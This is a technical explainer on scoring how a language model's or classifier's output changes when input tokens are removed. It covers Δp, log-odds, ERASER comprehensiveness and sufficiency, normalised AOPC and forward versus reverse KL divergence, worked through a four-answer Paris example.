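# Measuring how a model's output changes when input tokens are removed: probability difference, KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and perplexity

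## What is being compared when tokens are removed from a model's input?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A text classifier takes the same kind of sequence but returns a probability for every label, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Both outputs are probability distributions, which are lists of numbers that add up to one. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, groups the models by architecture. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 predict each token from the ones before it. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text in both directions at once and suit tasks that need comprehension, such as classification.

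To find out whether a model relied on some part of its input, researchers remove that part, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Here p is the model's distribution on the full input, and q is its distribution on the reduced input, meaning the tokens that remain after the removal. Four common measures of the difference between p and q are the drop in the predicted answer's probability, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the change in perplexity. The meaning of each measure depends on how the researcher removed the tokens and which part of p and q they compared.

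For example, a model might read a short passage and a question with four possible answers, Paris, Lyon, Nice and Rome. On the full input, it assigns them the probabilities p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01). The predicted class is Paris because it has the highest probability. A real language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Logit, surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

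The last layer of a network produces one raw score per outcome, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 4.25, 3.00, 2.20 and 0 give the p above, to two decimals. So do 14.25, 13.00, 12.20 and 10, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division. Only the gaps matter. The Paris logit stands 1.25 above the Lyon logit, which is ln(0.70/0.20). (Some writers also use "logit" for the log-odds of a single probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is a different number.)

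Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to one outcome. For Paris it is −ln 0.70 = 0.357 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Halving a probability always adds one bit of surprisal, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Many papers call surprisal the negative log-likelihood.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The entropy of p is 0.834 nats. A model certain of one answer would have an entropy of zero, and one that gave each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 would have an entropy of 1.386 nats.

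Cross-entropy is also an average surprisal, but the outcomes come from outside the model, usually from a list of correct answers or human-written text. Suppose the model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20. The surprisals are 0.357 and 1.609 nats, and the cross-entropy is their mean, 0.983 nats. If the targets are a distribution instead of a list, the probabilities in that distribution are the weights for the average.

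### Ways of reducing the input

"The same input without this sentence" can mean several things. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings 26 explanation methods into one framework, gives a useful condition for removal. After some features are removed, the output should depend only on those that remain. The output after removal, q, should therefore be the same whatever the removed word was. Blurring part of a photograph fails this condition because large shapes are still visible.

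The simplest way to remove tokens from text is to delete them, which shortens the sequence and shifts every later token to an earlier position. Replacement keeps the length the same by putting a mask token, a padding token or a vector of zeros in place of each removed token. Encoder-only models are pretrained to fill in masked words, so the mask token appears in their training data, but decoder-only models usually have no such token.

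*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposes a more elaborate kind of replacement, out of concern that erased sentences look unlike anything in the training data. A second model suggests likely words for the gap, the model under study runs on the sentence with each candidate filled in, and q is the average of the outputs, weighted by how likely each candidate is. This slightly changes what is measured, because if the rest of the sentence makes the missing word easy to guess, q is close to p even where leaving the gap empty would have made the model badly wrong.

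Blocking attention leaves the tokens in place and stops the model from using them. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position gathers information from other positions through attention, a weighted average. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, work out when blocking amounts to deletion. They multiply each token's term in the weighted average by a survival weight, 1 for a kept token and 0 for a removed one, in the numerator and the denominator alike. With a weight of 0 the token drops out of both sums and the remaining attention weights again add up to one. All the other operations in the network act on each position separately. So if every attention head in every layer applies the block, the remaining tokens go through exactly the states they would have had without the removed token, except that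 they keep their old position numbers. (At least one token must stay visible at every position, or the denominator would be zero.)

The block has to cover every head in every layer, because otherwise q can still depend on the removed tokens through the heads left unblocked. A partial block may suit a researcher who is studying the blocked heads, but it measures the effect of cutting off those heads' access to the tokens rather than the effect of removing the tokens entirely.

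Truncation removes every token before a chosen point. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, ran GPT-2 and GPT-J on contexts of every length up to 1,023 tokens and compared each output with the one for the longest context. They consider this fair because developers usually train these models on fixed-length chunks that begin anywhere in a document. In one of their passages, a barn owl swoops into a dining room, a guest flees, and her husband explains that she is mortally afraid of birds. When the context starts after the owl, the top predictions at the position of "birds" are "the", "them", "him", "Harry" and "spiders". However, truncation can't isolate a sentence in the middle. Adding a token at the start of the context shows only what it contributes beyond the tokens after it, so a word that repeats later information will look unimportant.

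Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested how much the choice of removal method matters in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed the same random tokens in five different ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. They used BERT and RoBERTa on two classification datasets, with ten training runs each, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens. On film-review sentences, replacing tokens with zero vectors left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than replacing them with mask tokens, and deleting tokens left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention to them. Averaging over likely replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. For models with ordinary training, they recommend blocking attention or using mask tokens, because they take a smaller fall in accuracy to mean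 a less unusual input.

That last step is an inference, but it is hard to dispute that the same missing words can give quite different q's depending on how they are removed. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) deals with this by averaging its results over deletion, blocked attention and mask tokens. The average depends less on any one method, but it doesn't show how much the results differ between methods. A published figure for output change should therefore be accompanied by the removal method.

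### Removing a part or keeping only that part

A researcher can remove the suspected tokens and keep the rest, or keep only the suspected tokens. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, turned both tests into standard scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the researcher deletes the tokens that an explanation marks as important. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. In the paper's example, a model answers a multiple-choice question with "Forest". If the explanation is good, deleting its tokens should lower the model's confidence in "Forest", while keeping only those tokens should leave it nearly unchanged. A good explanation therefore scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, which confuses many first-time readers of the tables.

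Deleting a set of words (the comprehensiveness test) and keeping only those words (the sufficiency test) can give conflicting results about their importance. If a passage names Paris in two separate sentences, deleting one changes almost nothing, because either sentence alone is enough to produce the answer. If the answer follows only from two sentences together, deleting either one ruins the prediction, even though neither is enough by itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They trace this to an ambiguity in the explanation itself, since highlighting words can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it.

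When only some tokens are kept, the resulting output can also be compared with different baselines. ERASER compares it with the output on the full input. *Explaining by Removing* also describes comparing the output on a single kept feature with the output on an empty input, which measures how much the feature contributes on its own. Some tokens should usually stay in both runs. When the input consisted of a question and a document, Hase and colleagues never removed the question, because nothing else in the input indicates how to process the document. The Paris example likewise removes tokens only from the passage.

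### Three targets

Given p and q, the researcher has to decide what to measure. People often conflate three targets: the model's own prediction on the full input, the correct answer, and the whole distribution. *Explaining by Removing* distinguishes them in its notation. Some methods track the output for the class of interest. Others compute a loss, meaning a penalty for error, between the reduced-input output and the true label. A third group computes the loss between the reduced-input output and the full-input output, without using the true label.

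To measure the change in the model's own prediction, the researcher finds the predicted class under p and then looks up the probability of that same class under q. Shanklin and colleagues define the measure this way, keeping the class fixed when they evaluate the model on other inputs. Without that rule, the comparison can fail completely. If a removal swapped the probabilities of Paris and Lyon, so that Lyon had 0.70 and Paris 0.20, the top probability would still be 0.70, and the removal would seem to have had no effect.

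When the model is wrong, the predicted class and the correct answer are different targets, and wrong predictions are often the ones people most want explained. Removing a misleading sentence then lowers the predicted class's score and may raise the correct answer's, so the sign of the change can depend on which target is measured. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context harms language models, measures the correct answer's logit. In one test, the prompt opened with a helpful and an irrelevant prefix together, and the intervention blocked attention to the prefix text. The correct answer's logit fell by between 0.026 and 0.145 across five models. A fall of 0.145 in the Paris logit, with the other three unchanged, would take Paris from 0.70 to about 0.67. If the other logits fell by the same amount, the probability wouldn't change, so a logit change is hard to interpret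 on its own.

In running text, the "correct answer" is the token that came next, and Cífka and Liutkus doubt that it is a good target for explanation. Its surprisal depends only on the probability of that token, while the distribution may include many other plausible continuations. They compare whole distributions instead, and point out that this measures how much the output changes, not how well the model performs.

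For an answer many tokens long, researchers can score one fixed text under both the full input and the input with tokens removed. Liaw and colleagues do this with a completion that the model generated once, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines its leave-one-out score as the fall in a response's log-probability when one piece of context is removed. The formula looks the same wherever the text came from, but the target is the model's own prediction if the model generated the text and the correct answer if a person wrote it as the reference.

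### Three removals from the same passage

Now take three different pieces out of the passage, one at a time, and run the model again after each.

| Answer | p, full input | q, removal A | q, removal B | q, removal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.7899 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Nice | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Rome | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Removal A made the model less sure of Paris and spread the lost probability over the other three answers without changing their order. Removal B left the probabilities of Paris and Nice unchanged and swapped those of Lyon and Rome, so an answer that was very unlikely given the full input became the second most likely. The entropy after removal B is still 0.834 nats because the same four probabilities are there in a different order, so comparing only the entropies of p and q would miss the change. Removal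 C made the model more confident in Paris even though it had less input, cutting the probability of Nice from about one in eleven to one in ten thousand and adding the difference to Paris.

Which removal mattered most depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking why the model said Paris will probably choose A, the only removal that lowered the probability of Paris. If the correct answer is Lyon, A raised the probability of the correct answer, B reduced it to almost zero, and C left it unchanged. Someone who cares about which answers remain possible could argue for C, which cut one answer's probability by a factor of 900. Paris remains the most likely answer after every removal, so a count of changed answers would give all three a score of zero.

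## How much probability does the predicted class lose?

The simplest measure of output change is a subtraction. For the predicted class c,

Δp = p(c) − q(c)

In the Paris example, removal A gives 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, removal B gives 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, and removal C gives 0.70 − 0.7899, or about −0.09. B scores zero because the formula does not include Lyon and Rome, the two answers B affected.

Δp is easy to explain. In removal A, the probability of Paris fell by 20 percentage points. However, the possible range of Δp depends on the original probability. With p(c) = 0.70, Δp must lie between −0.30 and 0.70. If the original probability is 0.40, the loss can be at most 0.40, however heavily the model relied on the missing words.

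A negative value means that the model became more confident after the removal. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if the deleted words were supposed to be the reason for the prediction. But if a passage mostly supports Paris and contains one sentence in favour of Nice, deleting that sentence should raise the probability of Paris. An oddly shortened input can also raise a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the missing words, and Δp alone can't distinguish the two cases. Negative values also cancel positive ones in an average, so the mean of A and C is 0.055, smaller than the change in either.

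### Probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds

Δp is older than the language models to which researchers now apply it. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, used it to explain classifiers whose inputs are lists of attributes, such as a patient's age and symptoms. They compared the model's prediction for a case with its prediction when one attribute was unknown, and set the plain difference beside two logarithmic versions:

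- log-probability drop = ln p(c) − ln q(c)
- log-odds drop = ln[p(c)/(1 − p(c))] − ln[q(c)/(1 − q(c))]

The log-probability drop is the rise in the predicted class's surprisal. For removal A it is 0.336 nats, and the log-odds drop is 0.847 nats. For a single input, all three versions rank removals in the same order, because the starting probability p(c) is the same for every removal and each score rises as q(c) falls. The choice matters when a researcher compares or averages scores across inputs with different starting probabilities.

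Suppose a removal lowers the predicted class's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits alone. The odds of that class against all the others fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, wherever they started. The fall in probability depends very much on the starting point:

| p(c) | q(c) | Δp | Log-probability drop | Log-odds drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.931 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 2.00 |
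| 0.90 | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.494 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.169 | 0.431 | 1.269 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 1.910 | 2.00 |

(The last row needs more than two classes, since the predicted class of a two-class model has a probability of at least 0.5.)

The same drop in the logit can lower the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.93 in one two-class model and from 0.60 to 0.17 in another. This effect, called saturation, occurs because the curve that turns log-odds into probability flattens near 0 and 1. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a probability of 0.60 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so a small change in the logit moves the probability about 24 times as far at 0.60 as at 0.99.

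Taking logarithms of the probabilities only partly fixes this. The log-probability drop is close to the log-odds drop for an unlikely outcome, but close to Δp for a confident prediction. Only the log-odds drop is the same in every row.

Whether saturation is a flaw depends on the question. If someone wants to know whether the model would still have given its answer, 0.06 is the right size for the change, since the model would still have given it with 93 per cent confidence. But 0.06 is badly misleading as a measure of how much support the words provided, because the model may have had more support than it needed. Log-odds can instead make a negligible change look large. A fall from 0.99999 to 0.9999 counts as 2.3 nats, more than any row in the table, though nobody using the model would notice it. Saturation also affects dataset averages. Very confident predictions add little to a mean Δp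 unless the removal is drastic, so the mean mostly describes inputs on which the model was less sure before the removal.

The log-probability drop doesn't reflect the absolute size of the change, since halving the probability always gives the same drop, however unlikely the outcome already was. It is still the practical choice for long answers because log-probabilities add up over tokens, which also connects it to perplexity. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its joint probability is about 0.001, so the Δp of the whole answer can't exceed that.

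### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the average over removal sizes

The ERASER benchmark applied Δp to explanations of text classifiers. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that model m gives its predicted class j on the full input x, and r for the tokens that an explanation marks as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x∖r is the input without the marked tokens. Both are Δp, with a different reduced input in each. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes them as the common way to test whether highlighted words reflect what a model used, and adds that they are specific diagnostic tests to read alongside other properties of an explanation.

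Many explanation methods produce a score for every token instead of a marked set, so someone has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues first took as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators had marked on average in that dataset. This is cheap, but the result hangs on one arbitrary number. Their alternative, which they adapted from work on image classifiers, averages over several cut-offs. They rank the tokens by importance, delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn, record Δp each time and take the mean. The name for this mean is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

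AOPC = (1/(|B| + 1)) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], summed from k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of removal sizes, five in this case, and rₖ is the set of tokens deleted at size k. Suppose the five deletions lower the predicted class's probability by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, for a total of 0.90. The sum also includes a term for k = 0, which is zero because no tokens are deleted, so the formula divides by six and gives 0.15. Leaving out that term and dividing by five would give 0.18 for the same model and explanation.

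Percentages were meant to make datasets with different text lengths comparable, but they do so only roughly. The medical articles in the benchmark average 4,761 tokens, so the top 1 per cent is about 48 tokens. The sentence pairs in its e-SNLI dataset average 16 tokens, so the top 1 per cent is less than one token.

Deleting half of a text often hurts a prediction no matter which half is deleted, so a comprehensiveness score needs to be compared with the score for a random ordering of the words. On film reviews, random orderings scored 0.058 and orderings by the model's attention weights scored 0.129. Orderings from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the input, scored 0.187. For sufficiency, where lower is better, random orderings scored 0.330 on the same reviews and LIME scored 0.093. On e-SNLI, attention had a sufficiency score of 0.583, worse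 than the 0.487 for random orderings, so the words with the most attention preserved less of the prediction than randomly chosen words.

On the medical articles, the classifier performed poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.429, and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.046. Yet two methods had sufficiency scores of −0.138 and −0.128, because the model was more confident when given fragments than when given the whole article. It's hard to see these scores as evidence of good explanations, even though they are among the best in the benchmark under the rule that lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues describe a related criterion, PGU, which avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the change, so that a rise in confidence counts against an explanation as much as a fall does.

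### Changed labels and the top ten predictions

Some researchers record only whether the predicted label changed, instead of measuring the change in probability. This is easy to understand and works on systems that return an answer without probabilities. But it ignores changes that don't cross the decision boundary and exaggerates tiny changes that do. In a two-class model, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full one.

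A finer version counts how many important tokens must be removed before the label flips. This recovers some of the lost detail, since a prediction that survives twenty deletions presumably had more support in the input than one that survives only two. The count still depends on how close the original prediction was to the decision boundary and on how many tokens the model uses.

Next-token prediction raises a different concern, because the top token may be only one of several good continuations. For this reason, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) measured output change in three ways in their paper on *SyntaxShap*, a method that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to score its words. Each time, they kept the top-scoring words and masked the others.

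Their fidelity score is the average Δp of the predicted token, so it is the same measure as sufficiency. They usually replaced each removed word with a null token, but also tried random words from the vocabulary.

Their "probability divergence at K" takes the K most likely tokens under p, sums the differences between their probabilities under p and q, and averages that sum over sentences. They set K to 10, reasoning that most sentences have several possible completions that are synonyms or fit the meaning. The differences keep their signs, so the sum is the total probability that the original top ten lost, and shifts within the group cancel out. If the ten tokens hold 0.95 of the probability before and after removal, the score is zero, even if their order has completely reversed.

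Their "accuracy at K" is the share of the original top K tokens that remain in the top K afterwards. It ignores the tokens' probabilities and their order within the top K.

The Paris example has only four answers, so K = 2 is the natural choice. (With K = 4, the divergence would always be zero, since both distributions add up to one.)

| Score | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|
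| Δp | 0.20 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Log-probability drop, nats | 0.336 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Log-odds drop, nats | 0.847 | 0 | −0.477 |
| Label changed | no | no | no |
| Probability lost by the top two | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Share of the top two retained | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Scoring the top two answers instead of one puts B ahead of A, because the score now includes the collapse in Lyon's probability. This doesn't help with C, where the answer that vanished was in third place. A cut-off at ten has the same effect in a real vocabulary. A change in the eleventh token's probability affects the score only by taking probability from the top ten or giving it to them.

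Amara and colleagues tested their explanations on two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, keeping half of each sentence's words. On a dataset of sentences and their negations, keeping a random half lowered the combined probability of Mistral's original top ten predictions by 0.574 on average. Keeping the half chosen by the weighted version of SyntaxShap lowered it by 0.449. A standard sampling method based on Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, did worse than random choice, with a reduction of 0.684. On GPT-2, the same sampling method lowered the probability by 0.251, about half the random figure of 0.501. This suggests that either the quality of an explanation method or the score itself depends on the model.

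### Why a score of 0.25 can be high for one model and low for another

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normalized AOPC* that much of the difference between models comes from the score itself. They object to the common practice of computing AOPC for two models and concluding that the one with the higher comprehensiveness has the more faithful explanations, meaning explanations that better reflect how the model works. They found eleven studies in leading venues that compared models this way, including Hase and colleagues' study of removal methods.

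Their version of AOPC removes one token at a time until none is left and averages the drop over all the steps. This average is the comprehensiveness score if the most important tokens are removed first, and the sufficiency score if the least important are removed first.

Take two tiny models with four inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

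With all four inputs present, both models output 1.0. Each input's true importance is its coefficient, so both models can be explained perfectly. Removing inputs in order of importance cumulatively lowers f₁'s output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. f₂ gets the better score because it relies on fewer inputs, even though both explanations are equally correct. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be a good property in a model, but they want it measured separately.

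Interactions between inputs have an even larger effect. Suppose a third model, f₃, outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. A fourth, f₄, has the same weights but adds each one only if both inputs in the pair are present. Removing one input from f₃ doesn't change its output, much as deleting one of two sentences that name Paris changes nothing. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and found that comprehensiveness ranges from 0.325 to 0.60 for f₃ and from 0.65 to 0.925 for f₄, so even the worst explanation of f₄ scores higher than the best explanation of f₃.

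Their remedy is to place each score within the range that is attainable for that model on that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A raw comprehensiveness of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for f₁, whose limits are 0.50 and 0.75, and about 0.45 for f₂, whose limits are 0.35 and 0.90. For f₃ it becomes 1, the best possible score.

Finding the limits takes the most computation. An exact search tries every order in which N tokens can be removed, which is N factorial, or about 479 million orders for 12 tokens. For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of the paper's datasets. With that setting, a 512-token input took about ten minutes with BERT on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. News articles from AG-News needed a beam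 of 1,000, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed, though the paper does not verify this.

The tests covered twelve models with four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), five datasets and eight explanation methods. On short Yelp reviews, with a median length of five words, the exact search showed that the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

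To see how much normalisation changes the kind of comparisons papers publish, they ranked the models and the explanation methods before and after applying it. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
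|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the rankings of models most for comprehensiveness on AG-News and for sufficiency on SST-2 and Yelp, while the rankings of explanation methods mostly held. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all datasets, but the order of the models did not change at all for sufficiency on SNLI. It makes sense that the rankings of explanation methods mostly held, because for one model and one input, normalisation subtracts a constant and divides by a positive constant, which can't reorder the methods. Their order can change only when scores are averaged across inputs, because each input has its own limits.

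Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model also trained on IMDB. The authors suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that current explanation methods do not assume, but this is a guess.

The toy examples alone make a strong case for normalising comparisons between models. But the normalised score measures how close an explanation came to the best available order, not how much probability the model lost. When a model's two limits are close together, a trivial difference in probability can also become a large difference in the normalised score, so the raw values and the limits are worth publishing too. The authors expect label-flip counts to have a similar problem, because a model that relies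 on few words needs fewer deletions to flip, but they did not test this.

### When comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree

Normalisation leaves another conflict untouched, one that arises within a single model on a single input. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that the two criteria can rank explanations in opposite orders rests on an example small enough to check by hand. An input has four words, and the model gives its predicted class a probability of 1.00 when all four are present. Three explanations each mark two words:

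| Marked words | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Words 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency because they preserve more of the predicted class's probability on their own, but words 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness because deleting them removes nearly all of it. This disagreement doesn't require odd behaviour from the model, since adding a word never lowers the probability in this example.

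Deleting a set of words is the same as keeping only the others, so the comprehensiveness of words 3 and 4, 0.95, is also the sufficiency score of words 1 and 2. Sufficiency measures how much probability the predicted class loses when the model sees only the marked words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when the model sees only the unmarked words. Because these are different inputs, there is no reason to expect the two scores to agree.

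Deleting one word at a time gives yet another answer. The probability falls by 0.60 without word 1, and by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 without words 2, 3 and 4. Marking the two words with the largest drops selects words 1 and 2, the worst of the three pairs on both criteria. Word 1 matters a great deal when the other three words are present, but hardly at all when only word 2 is. Yet an explanation that assigned the four words exactly these scores would be perfect under another criterion, explanation infidelity, which in the version used here checks whether each word's score matches the drop in probability when that word is removed.

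Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single correct criterion. Since highlighted words are ambiguous, they think the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice has to give the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules forbids leaving any of them out. That seems to favour comprehensiveness, because if a notice omits a strong reason, the model's score for refusal may stay high even after every listed reason is removed. But the fit is imperfect. When two reasons would each have been enough for a refusal, removing only one of them can leave the score high, as with the two sentences that name Paris.

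## What does KL divergence measure, and why does its direction matter?

Removal B left the probability of Paris unchanged, so every score based on Paris alone gave it a zero. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence includes all the outcomes. For each outcome y it takes the log ratio ln[p(y)/q(y)], which is the rise in that outcome's surprisal after the removal. It then averages the log ratios, with the full-input probabilities as weights:

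KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × ln[p(y)/q(y)], summed over all outcomes y

This is forward KL. For removal A, the terms are:

| Answer | p | q | ln(p/q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.2355 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| Nice | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.511 | −0.0460 |
| Rome | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.609 | −0.0161 |

The last column adds up to 0.092 nats. Three of the four terms are negative because Lyon, Nice and Rome became more likely after the removal. The sum can never be negative, though, and the proof is short. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) and averaging under p gives

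Σ p(y) × ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) × [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0

The left-hand side is forward KL with its sign reversed, so forward KL is at least zero, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. A removal that raises the model's confidence therefore can't cancel out one that lowers it, unlike in the average of Δp over removals A and C.

The sign of a single term is still informative. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses the log ratio at each token that occurs in a text to find the passages where a model should adapt its weights. The ratio is positive where distant context makes the token more likely and negative where it makes the token less likely. The method uses the ratio's absolute value, so it counts both effects, and performance fell by 3 to 5 per cent when it ignored negative values.

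Forward KL is also a difference between two average surprisals. If answers come up with the frequencies in p, their average surprisal under q is 0.9267 nats for removal A. Under p itself it is 0.8343 nats, the entropy of p. The difference is the same 0.092. *Learning to Explain* (2018) puts this in terms of message length: a code designed for q, but used to transmit answers that follow p, is longer than it needs to be. Here the waste is 0.092 nats per answer, or about 0.13 bits. (The exponential of this average is a ratio of perplexities.)

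### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL exchanges the two distributions, so the reduced-input probabilities become the weights:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y)/p(y)]

| | Removal A | Removal B | Removal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, nats | 0.092 | 0.569 | 0.528 |
| Reverse KL, nats | 0.110 | 0.569 | 0.095 |

Forward and reverse KL are equal for B, because B only swapped the probabilities of two answers, and they are close for A. For C, forward KL is more than five times as large as reverse KL.

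Removal C cut the probability of Nice from 0.09 to 0.0001, a factor of 900. Forward KL multiplies the logarithm of that factor, 6.80, by Nice's probability on the full input, 0.09, which gives 0.612. The rise in the probability of Paris subtracts 0.085. Reverse KL weights Nice by only 0.0001, so its drop changes the score by less than 0.001 nats, and nearly the whole score comes from the modest rise in Paris.

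Suppose a passage includes the sentence "The meeting was not in Nice", and the model gives Nice a probability of 0.0001. Removing that sentence raises the probability to 0.09. This is removal C with p and q exchanged, so forward KL is 0.095 and reverse KL is 0.528. Forward KL is large when the removal nearly rules out an outcome that the full input supported, while reverse KL is large when an outcome becomes plausible only after the removal. Forward KL can therefore make a sentence look unimportant if its only function is to rule out an answer.

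Forward KL measures how poorly the reduced-input distribution predicts the model's answers on the full input, while reverse KL measures how poorly the full-input distribution predicts the model's answers on the reduced input.

Most removal studies use forward KL, with p as the reference. They try to explain the output on the full input, so it makes sense to weight each outcome by its probability there. Forward KL is also practical because each input has one p and many possible q's. The entropy of p is the same for all of them, so ranking removals by forward KL is the same as ranking them by cross-entropy. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) use the same equivalence in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* to compare text generators with human text. They point out that it fails for reverse KL, because the entropy of q varies between generators.

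Research outside explanation also follows this convention. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studies how to compress the results a transformer stores for earlier tokens, and measures the damage as KL from the uncompressed model's output to the compressed one's. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) computes KL in the same direction at individual layers, comparing a model that has read a context and a question with one that has read only the question. Still, both directions are worth reporting if the removed text might have ruled answers out.

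In either direction, KL measures how much the distribution changed, but not whether the model moved towards a particular answer. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) object to KL as a measure of persuasion for this reason. KL also doesn't account for how similar the answers are. If a film review moves probability away from a one-star rating, KL is the same whether the probability goes to two stars or to five, as long as those two ratings started out equally likely.

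Their alternative, the targeted persuasion score, requires a target answer and a penalty for moving probability between any two answers. It measures how much closer the context brings the distribution to the target. In its simplest form, which ignores similarity between answers, it is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. This is Δp with a chosen target in place of the predicted class.

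### Infinite values and very small probabilities

If q gives zero probability to an outcome that has a nonzero probability under p, the log ratio has no finite value. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines KL as infinite in that case, which is the usual convention. Outcomes that are possible only under q add nothing to forward KL, because they have no weight in the average.

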